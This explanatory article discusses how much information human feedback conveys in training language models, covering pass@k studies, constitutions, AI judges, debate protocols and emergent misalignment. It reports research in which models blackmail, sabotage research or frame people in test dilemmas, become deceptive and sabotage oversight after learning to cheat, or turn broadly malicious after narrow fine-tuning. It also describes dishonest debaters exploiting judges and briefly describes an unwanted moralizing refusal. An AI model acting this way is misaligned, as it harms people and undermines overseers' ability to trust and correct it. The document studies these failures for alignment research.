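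Common training methods don't screen outputs in this way. Foster and colleagues cite a proof that the number of judgments needed by a standard form of DPO, which collects judgments on the policy's own outputs during training, can grow with the coverage value itself. Choosing outputs deliberately can also help in practice. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) reports that using a model's internal representations to look for varied outputs worked better than random sampling for most combinations of model and task.

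### How training can lose good behavior

Good coverage at the start doesn't guarantee that training will find the best behavior. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues measure coverage by the average number of tries a model needs to produce one of the best responses. They construct a problem in which the base model needs at most six tries, but the number of steps policy gradient needs to get within e of the best reward grows exponentially with 1/√e. During training, the average reward keeps rising while the best response becomes exponentially rare.

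For example, suppose the best reply has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.2, a nearly as good reply has a reward of 0.95 and a probability of 0.7, and a bad reply has a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.1. Policy gradient changes each reply's score in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which is 0.865. This product is 0.027 for the best reply and 0.060 for the nearly as good one. The nearly as good reply's score rises so much faster that the probability of the best reply falls at first.

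A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. A strong penalty keeps the policy too close to the base model to improve much, and a weak one takes effect only after the best response has become very rare. Huang and colleagues' solution is to use a strong penalty but regularly replace the reference model with the latest policy. If each round reaches its ideal policy, the factors exp(r/τ) multiply, and after t rounds the average reward is within

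τ·(ln C)/t

of the best possible, where C is the number of tries that the base model needs. With C equal to a million and τ = 1, 138 rounds bring the shortfall down to 0.1. The number of rounds depends only on the logarithm of C, but the number of outputs that their versions of PPO and GRPO have to generate still grows in proportion to C.

The theory assumes that the reward is correct. When the reward model is trained on human comparisons, resetting the reference also makes the penalty less effective at preventing overoptimization, because each reset lets the policy move further from the base model.

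### The pass@k experiments

Much of the evidence on whether feedback builds new abilities uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, the model has a 1% chance of solving the problem in one attempt and a 92% chance of solving it within 256.

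*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on math, programming and visual reasoning. Programs rather than people checked the answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one math benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

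This reversal can happen if training makes some problems easier and others harder. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. With 256 attempts, it almost certainly solves both. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 100% and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises from 5% to 50%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues also measured how probable base models considered solutions that the trained models wrote for two competition problems. The base models assigned these solutions about the same probability as their own more typical ones. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k they tested. One would expect this if written solutions provide information that rewards for a model's own attempts do not.

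### What pass@k can and cannot show

A high pass@k shows that the base model can produce correct answers given enough samples, but not that it reached them by sound reasoning. Answers in the AIME, a difficult American math competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. Programming problems provide better evidence, because a random guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

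A low pass@k doesn't show that an ability is missing either. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If training raised its success rate on that problem to 10%, pass@256 would make an existing ability look new.

Pass@k also gives the same score to a model that succeeds once in 256 attempts as to one that always succeeds. Most users see only one answer, so how often the model succeeds matters more to them than whether the ability existed before training. It matters to raters too, because they have to read many outputs to find and judge a behavior that appears once in 256.

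### Random rewards and single examples

If training mostly brings out existing abilities, it might work even with feedback that contains almost no information. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) cites one study in which spurious rewards reproduced much of the gain from reinforcement learning, and another in which one training example recovered most of the gain from a full dataset.

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so any improvement has to come from the model and the training algorithm. The rewards from a single example carry very little, because they depend only on which answer is correct, however many attempts the model makes. If that answer is a whole number below 1,000, the rewards can reveal at most ten bits.

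A model can improve without new information by concentrating on outputs to which it already assigns high probability. Kulkarni and colleagues' base Qwen model improved when it always output the most probable token. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite work in which sampling from a sharpened version of the base distribution, which gives likely outputs even more weight, matched or outperformed reinforcement learning.

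This helps only if the likely outputs are also the good ones. A base model might be equally likely to criticize a user's writing bluntly or gently, and random rewards could push it either way, but they can't steer it toward the style people prefer. So a gain in accuracy is poor evidence that the model learned much from the feedback, but these results don't show that a model can match human preferences without feedback.

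### Longer training and larger models

One objection to Yue and colleagues is that the models they tested had not been trained long enough. ProRL, a 2025 project that reset its reference model during training, reported that prolonged training expanded the set of problems a model could solve.

Yang tested this with 20 released models, including a later version of ProRL. Each had started from a model that already wrote out long chains of reasoning. Yang gave every model and its starting point eight attempts per problem and divided the change in pass@1 into three parts:

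- **Finishing:** the model reaches an answer before its token limit more often.
- **Reliability:** the answers it finishes are right more often.
- **Reach:** it solves problems on which the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the reverse.

When each model ran with the token limit used in its training, finishing added an average of 1.7 percentage points on physics problems, reliability added 2.6, and reach added 0.3. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and math problems. ProRL's gain on physics came entirely from finishing.

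Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved. After running more attempts and reading the solutions, Yang found that only five still looked like new abilities. The starting model solved most of the others when given more attempts. This is strong evidence that the released models mainly became more reliable, at least in physics and math. But their starting models had already learned reasoning from stronger models' solutions, which may have left little for reinforcement learning to add.

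Training that starts directly from a base model has given different results. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a trillion-weight model this way. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while its pass@1 kept rising. They concluded that the model first discovers new solutions and then learns to produce them reliably. Some of the early rise may have come from learning the required answer format. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models partway through pretraining, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on grade-school math. However, 32 attempts can miss many abilities a model already has.

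The same caution applies to *KARL* (2026), which trained a model to search for information over many steps. The trained model did better with two attempts than the original did with 16. Of the prompts the original had never solved in 16 attempts, 37.2% became at least partly solvable, though none was in the training data. But a model that solves a prompt 4% of the time has about an even chance of failing it 16 times in a row, so the original could probably already solve some of these prompts. In tests of factual knowledge with up to 256 attempts, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that the trained models' lead narrowed as attempts increased, which suggests that training had improved recall of facts already stored in the models.

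Cai and colleagues got the clearest increase at a high number of attempts. Before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of its ability. Those 60 or so solutions helped the model start succeeding on problems where it had been getting no useful rewards. Across five models and three math tests, the method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The gain supports combining feedback with examples, but it doesn't show what feedback can do alone.

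### Building new combinations of skills

Natural problems make it hard to know what a model could already do. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) avoided this problem by teaching small models two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. The test problems required two to four operations in a row, including at least one of each, and the model earned a reward only if every step was right.

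These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, with 64 attempts at each of 150 new problems:

| Training before reinforcement learning | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

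The model that had learned operations F and G separately performed each one perfectly but never combined them successfully, so it had no successes to learn from. After 100 combined examples, it succeeded occasionally, and reinforcement learning then raised both pass@1 and pass@64. The higher pass@64 means that the model solved problems it had previously failed to solve in 64 attempts.

A second model, Gemma-3-1B, learned to combine the operations without any combined examples. Before reinforcement learning, it also failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems, but with 64 attempts at each of 2,000 training problems, it solved 6 of them at least once. If it solved each of those 6 only once, it succeeded in about one in 20,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 on the test problems to 47.6%.

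The formula for the ideal policy can't explain this result, because it treats each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning from a success on one problem can make success more likely on another. A few lucky successes on easy problems can therefore eventually lead to successes on much harder ones. Qu also cites experiments in which models learned a new combination of two known functions through reinforcement learning and then applied what they had learned in new settings.

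### When feedback does more than select

If every judged output comes from the unchanged base model, as in best-of-n sampling, feedback can only select among behaviors the model already has. Training with a single verdict on each complete output is nearly as limited when the model never succeeds on the harder prompts and its successes on easier ones don't carry over. For feedback to build new behavior, the model has to learn from its successes and then produce new outputs for people or programs to judge. It also needs either some complete successes to start from or credit for partial progress. Qu's results suggest that it usually needs the component skills as well, since all three of Qu's models failed completely when they had learned only F.

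None of these experiments used human preferences. A pass-or-fail check gives two failed attempts the same reward, but a person may be able to say which came closer. Comparisons can therefore reward progress without anyone defining the steps in advance. They can also reward something that only looks like progress, as with the robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball.

When people can't recognize partial progress, comparisons are useful only if the model already behaves well fairly often. If it does so 5% of the time, about 9,500 of 100,000 comparisons will pair a good output with a bad one. If it does so one time in a million, a set as large as the 1.4 million comparisons used for Llama 2 would include only about three such pairs.

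## Whether principles, AI judges and debate get more from each judgment

Besides choosing the better of two model responses, people can grade a response, correct it, write a better one or state a rule that covers thousands of responses. The counting bound limits only what they can convey in a given number of yes/no answers.

### What each kind of answer can carry

An answer that can take N forms carries at most log₂ N bits. A sentence carries less than the number of possible sentences would suggest, because a model can already guess much of it. If we use Ord's estimate that a model can learn about 3 bits from each token once it predicts text fairly well, the rough limits are:

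| Human input | Example | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Choosing between two answers | 1 |
| Score | Grading an answer out of ten | 3.3 |
| Correction | Replacing one word in a 500-word answer | 25 |
| Demonstration | Writing an answer of 300 tokens | 900 |
| Principle | Writing a rule of 15 tokens | 45 |

The correction carries 9 bits for the word's position and, with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, about 16 for its replacement. It also shows which part of the answer was wrong, whereas a choice between two long answers leaves the reason unclear.

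The demonstration contains the most bits, but most of them concern the wording of one answer. A principle contains fewer bits but can apply to prompts its author never thought of.

### Why one sentence can replace thousands of answers

Suppose a developer writes the rule "Don't tell an employer about an employee's health unless the employee agrees." A model might face 10,000 situations where it must decide whether to share something with an employer. If the right decisions were unrelated, people would have to supply 10,000 bits to specify them, but the rule takes about 45 bits.

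Pretraining supplies the rest, because it includes enough text about work, illness and consent for the model to apply the rule to a question about a sick note but not to one about a parking space. To a model without pretraining, the sentence would be 15 arbitrary symbols, and people would have to teach it their meaning through examples.

The rule still leaves some cases open, such as an employee who has posted online about an illness. If the model assigns equal probability to four readings of the rule, the developer has to supply two more bits of information, ideally through examples on which the readings differ.

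OpenAI uses examples like this in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. The examples usually pair a good response with a bad one, often on a hard prompt near a decision boundary, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The good response provides a plan, while the bad one starts by asking the user to consider the ethics of the business. Either could pass as "helpful and safe," and OpenAI argues that greater intelligence wouldn't be enough for a model to choose between them, because the choice depends on how people weigh competing values.

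### Written principles in training

Anthropic introduced a training method called Constitutional AI in 2022. A model answered harmful requests, used written principles to criticize and revise its answers, and was then trained on the revisions. Next, a model used the principles to choose one answer from each pair, and these choices replaced human harmfulness labels in training the reward model. People still compared answers for helpfulness.

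Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023 and a new one in January 2026. It made the change partly because Claude had struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses.

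The new constitution, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell and Carlsmith, relies heavily on what the model already knows. They expect Claude to reason with human concepts because it learned from human text. Apart from a few absolute prohibitions, they generally prefer explained principles to strict rules, because a model can generalize badly from a narrow rule. For example, if Claude learned to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that didn't serve the person, it might come to care more about protecting itself than about meeting people's needs.

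*Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that the constitution is over 35,000 tokens long. At 3 bits each, that is about 105,000 bits, which the 1,000 raters in the earlier example could match in a little over five hours. The constitution is useful because the people who wrote it could choose what to address, not because it carries an unusual amount of information. They could include requests for help with a biological weapon, which might hardly ever appear in a random sample of prompts.

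Writing down a principle doesn't make a model follow it. OpenAI was still revising its Model Spec in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and acknowledges that its models don't fully match the document. Training can lag behind the spec, teach conflicting behavior or miss unusual cases. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons.

### Training on reasons

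*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of teaching a model to behave ethically. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time when tested on fictional dilemmas in which it could achieve a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, using an AI judge to remove transcripts of bad behavior. They then generated new responses to such dilemmas with extra instructions, for example to be transparent and to think carefully about the AI's role, and deleted the instructions before training. In the new responses, the AI acted just as well as before but more often explained its ethical reasons.

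In the most efficient dataset, the user, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma. The user asked for advice about a situation where breaking a norm or evading oversight would help achieve a reasonable goal, and the AI gave a thoughtful answer in line with the constitution.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
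| Dilemmas like the test, good behavior with better reasons | 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits of a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in the audits' overall category for misaligned behavior. Anthropic had also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the test-like dilemmas. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

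Kutasov and colleagues think that training on the test-like dilemmas fixed a symptom but not the underlying problem. Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so when the model had to use software tools on its own, it fell back on expectations from pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AIs. Thousands of refusals in similar scenes fit both "behave ethically" and "resist the temptation in scenes like this," so they give the model little reason to learn the broader rule, whereas explanations can favor it. The researchers say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

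People wrote very little of the training text. Claude drafted the advice scenarios and responses, then reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response. Without this rewrite, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of 1%. In another experiment, training on AI-written documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

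### What AI judges can add

An AI can turn a few pages of principles into millions of labels but, like a reward model, can't create new information about what people want. This follows from the data-processing inequality. If someone computes Z from Y without any other access to X, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another on average.

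An AI judge's labels cannot contain more information about what people want than the human input and the judge's prior together. Suppose there are 16 equally likely policies for answering medical questions, so identifying the right one takes four bits. A written principle rules out 12, and the judge's prior rules out two of the remaining four. Together they provide three bits, so even a million labels from this judge contain at most three bits about which policy people want. One reliable human answer about a case on which the last two policies differ would identify the right one.

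Labels that give a model no new information can still improve it, because the inequality accounts for information but not computation. In the advice experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 produced better responses by rereading its drafts alongside the constitution. Training on those responses taught the same model to behave better without repeating this process each time.

The judge's prior helps when text contains plenty of evidence about what people want and the judge can recognize it, as when it checks whether an answer is rude or reveals a diagnosis. The prior misleads when the judge's standard of good behavior differs from people's. When Kutasov and colleagues selected responses to the test-like dilemmas with the reward model Anthropic used for RLHF, the results were even worse than with the AI judge. They believe the reward model judged appropriate behavior poorly in that setting. *Debate Helps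 Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also warns that machine labels can be brittle or exploitable.

More labels from the same judge only repeat such an error. More human labels likewise repeat people's biases, which are highly correlated across raters, according to UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*. But a few careful human labels can expose an AI judge's mistakes. If people disagree with the judge on 20% of prompts of a certain kind, labeling 100 of those prompts will reveal about 20 disagreements.

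### Debate with a person as the oracle

AI judges' labels aren't trustworthy on tasks where nobody can check them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate for such tasks in 2018. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is correct.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that debate can reduce the number of human judgments dramatically. They model a task as a long computation that sometimes has to ask an oracle, the human, a question. One example is checking a contract in which every passage requires human judgment. In the simplest version:

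1. Debater A writes out every step of the computation, predicting what a person would answer wherever it calls for judgment.
2. Debater B accepts the result or points to one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person if it involves human judgment. If the step is wrong, B wins, and otherwise A wins.

An honest B can always point to any mistake A makes, and B has nothing to attack when A is honest. The number of human answers needed therefore stays the same however long the computation is. For a contract with 10,000 clauses, a person could give one answer instead of 10,000.

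The final verdict still provides at most one bit about whether the contract is good, but debate can make the verdict much more reliable. If good and bad contracts are equally common, a rater who skims them and is right 55% of the time provides 0.007 bits per verdict. If debate raised the rater's accuracy to 95%, each verdict would provide 0.71 bits, about 100 times as much.

The savings are less certain when human answers are noisy. In that case, A states the probability that people will answer yes, and the judge checks a disputed probability by asking many people. The number of answers needed grows like K², where K measures how much the final result can change when the probabilities of human answers shift slightly. The protocol in the paper asks for

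192·(150K)²·ln 100

answers, which is about 20 million at K = 1, or half a year's work for the 1,000 raters. The version of the proof checked in Lean uses different constants.

K can also be large. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if people approve all 100 of its clauses. If the chance of approval falls from 100% to 99% for every clause, the chance that all of them pass falls from 100% to 37%. That drop is 63 times the drop for each clause, so K is at least 63. The debate would then need far more human answers than there are clauses.

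*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge has to read rather than the questions people have to answer. For a computation made of s elementary logical operations, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. With 2^40 operations, about a trillion, the judge reads 40 bits to learn which operation debater B disputes and three more for that operation's claimed output and two inputs. The result assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

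The 2023 theorems work with less powerful debaters, but the honest one still has to predict human judgments very accurately. People also have to be able to check the whole argument, given enough time. If raters consistently misjudge some kind of step, a dishonest debater can build an argument around it, and the protocol does not prevent this. The theorems also describe debaters that already use the right strategies, and training may not produce such debaters.

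### Obfuscated arguments

Writing out every step of an argument may be impractical, so some forms of debate let one debater divide a claim into a few subclaims, then divide one of those, and so on until a person can judge the remaining subclaim. A dishonest debater can exploit this with an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* illustrates the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater who denies that it has factors can pick a number X and claim that there are none below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which without finding a factor. Checking steps at random doesn't help much either. If an argument has 10,000 steps and one hidden flaw, checking 100 of them finds the flaw 1% of the time.

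Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is hard. They were more concerned by experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. For every question they had been studying, it seemed possible to construct a false argument that the judge couldn't distinguish from an honest one.

In response, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) no longer requires the second debater to find the flaw. The prover divides a claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns probabilities to them. The prover then has to pick a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low.

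Suppose a false claim rests on ten subclaims. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and calls the estimate too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so its average gain is zero. The estimator can reject the overall claim without locating the flaw. If each claim has few subclaims, the estimator's strategy takes only moderately more computation than the prover's.

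But the protocol also rejects some correct arguments. It can reliably accept an argument only if small errors in the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρ·e, for some moderate number ρ. For example, ρ is 4 when two thirds of studies support a drug and the conclusion depends on the majority, and 100 when 100 subclaims all have to be true. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected this condition because the original main theorem contained an error.

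Even a small ρ can leave a weak training signal. With d levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1). For ρ = 4 and ten levels, that is about one four-millionth of the largest reward in the final round, so noise in human answers could easily hide it. The reply therefore limits the problem of obfuscated arguments but doesn't remove it, and UK AISI considers all existing debate protocols insufficient in some way.

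Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that one AI system can prove its result to a judge without a second debater, if the result would stay the same when a share ε of the human answers changed. The judge then has to check on the order of 1/ε answers, which is 100 times a constant when ε is 1%. Their proof of this number assumes the AI can't break certain cryptography. When a result depends on every answer being right, no such shortcut exists in general.

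### Debate with real judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims in three short turns each. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but hearing a single AI argue for one answer did not improve it.

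An accuracy of 57.6% is still low. If either answer is equally likely to be right, each verdict carries about 0.017 bits, so one bit takes about 60 verdicts. Groups of people did better when the researchers weighted their votes, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%, but each group verdict required several people.

AI judges started with much higher accuracy and gained less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve the group's decisions, as one would expect if the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

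Debate is one of several methods for supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported progress on these methods in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

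## What the model does where nobody judged

People can judge only a tiny share of the prompts a model will receive. In the earlier example, where a model either helps or refuses on each of 1,000 inputs, 2^990 of the 2^1,000 possible behaviors match any ten judgments. On any input that nobody judged, the model helps in half of those behaviors and refuses in the other half, so the judgments alone give no reason to expect one over the other.

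The model's behavior in cases nobody judged depends on its prior and on how training works. UK AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* calls these influences inductive biases. They include the effects of the network's design, the training algorithm and the order of the data.

### Ten judgments and two rules

Suppose five of the ten requests come from people who want to hurt someone with a gun or a knife, and raters want the model to refuse. The other five are about cooking and travel, and raters want it to help. Two rules fit all ten judgments:

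- Refuse if the answer would help someone do harm.
- Refuse if the request mentions a weapon.

In the eleventh request, a parent asks how to lock up a hunting rifle. The model helps if it follows the harm rule and refuses if it follows the weapon rule.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds between two rules after some judgments are the prior odds times the ratio of the probabilities that the rules give to those judgments. Both rules predict the ten judgments equally well, so the ratio is 1. If the prior odds are three to one in favor of the weapon rule, they are still three to one after ten judgments, or after ten million of the same kind. A single judgment on the rifle question would show which rule is right if raters never made mistakes. If they were right 73% of the time, it would take about nine such judgments on average to move the odds to 20 to one in favor of the harm rule.

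D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new data from the same source. They distinguish this from cases in which the data favor the wrong rule. In one such case, a skin cancer classifier relied on ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink helped predict the diagnosis in the training images, so a classifier that ignored it would have scored worse. In an underspecified problem, a model with the right rule would score just as well, but nothing in the training process selects for it. Which rule the model learns can then depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed.

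McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting values of the last layer and the random order of the training examples. On the usual test, their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues also tested them on pairs in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

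McCoy and colleagues suggest that models with stronger inductive biases would vary less. But a stronger bias could also make all 100 copies fail in the same way.

### What a clean sample proves

If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the probability that n randomly chosen prompts include no failures is (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is close to exp(−np), which equals 5% when np = ln 20, or about 3. So if people judge n random outputs and find no failures, the failure rate is below about

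3/n

with 95% confidence. At any higher rate, a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time.

Three thousand clean judgments therefore still allow a failure rate of one in 1,000, or a million failures in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one in a billion takes three billion clean judgments, or 75 years of work for the 1,000 raters in the earlier example. Nayebi raised the same difficulty about rare states.

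Drug researchers use the 3/n rule when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it also works for subgroups of patients. For a model, if only 30 of the 3,000 prompts were medical, the limit for medical prompts is about 10%.

The rule also assumes that people notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If raters notice only one failure in ten, 3,000 clean judgments put the limit at 1% instead of 0.1%. If people start using the model for something new, the old sample puts no limit on the failure rate for the new prompts.

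The true failure rate may be far below 3/n, or even zero. A good prior could make a model safe on billions of prompts after very few judgments, but a random sample of practical size couldn't prove it.

### Testing where failures are likely

Suppose a model fails on only one kind of prompt. That kind makes up one in 10,000 of the prompts it receives, and the model fails on 10% of them, so its overall failure rate is one in 100,000. People would have to judge about 300,000 random outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If testers wrote prompts of that kind, people would have to judge only 29 outputs to have the same chance.

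Targeted tests are also more informative than random ones when they find no failures. If 300 judgments on these prompts find no failures, the failure rate among them is at most about 1%, so these prompts cause at most one failure per million uses. A random sample would need three million judgments without a failure to give a limit that low.

Someone first has to think of the right kind of prompt. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test that can help. Testers can compare results across groups of inputs, try inputs from a different source, or change one detail of an input and check whether the output changes as it should. In the weapons example, a tester could keep the rifle in the request and change only what the user wants to do with it.

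Targeted tests can still miss unfamiliar failures. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), when staff began using a model trained for long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on these failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

### Emergent misalignment

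A small amount of training can change a model's behavior far outside the subject of the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code containing a security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this at OpenAI and tried other subjects. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, with correct and incorrect answers, in each of eight areas, including health, law, math and car maintenance. They then asked the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

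Training on incorrect answers in any of the eight areas made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers, which are the errors raters are most likely to approve, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

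The effect can be large. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and was coherent 99% of the time. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a Llama model with 70 billion weights on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

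Whether misalignment appears also depends on how much of the data is bad. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with code it took 75%. Some bad behavior spread less widely. A model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks scored 0% on the main test, although it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

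### Why bad advice spreads

The car data fit both a narrow rule, "give bad advice about cars," and a broader one, "act like someone who gives bad advice." Pretraining text contains many careless or malicious characters, but few people who are reliable about everything except cars. The model's prior may therefore favor the broader rule.

Wang and colleagues found evidence for this explanation inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable patterns in text. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most after training on bad answers. They then strengthened each one and narrowed the list to the ten that most affected misalignment.

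The most influential feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona," responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues also found misalignment when they trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with rewards for incorrect answers. Rewards carry little information, so the researchers infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify," perhaps because the model already represents it. If pretraining allows a little feedback to specify good behavior, it can do the same for bad behavior.

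Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide further evidence that the prior matters. Misalignment varied widely between questions, and they could partly predict how misaligned a model's answer would be from the activity the question produced in the model before the narrow training. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well while staying better aligned. Unlike the differences between the BERT copies, which depended on chance, the variation here doesn't seem to have been an accident of one training run.

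### When good behavior spreads

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues further trained the model that had learned from 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Training it on 120 pieces of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training it instead on 120 pieces of correct health advice, which was unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5%. Some other kinds of misbehavior did not fully return to their original levels even after longer training.

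In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested whether good behavior spreads in a model without first making the model worse. They chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write difficult conversations in 12 areas, with criteria for a good response to each. These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run. For comparison, they trained a second model on only the ordinary data, with the same amount of computation.

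The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 tests built independently of the training data. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Scores improved significantly on 30 tests and declined significantly on three.

In another run, all the added conversations were about health, and the model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On impossible programming tasks, where the only way to pass is to cheat, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. But its 3.7-point gain on the questions used to measure emergent misalignment could have been due to chance.

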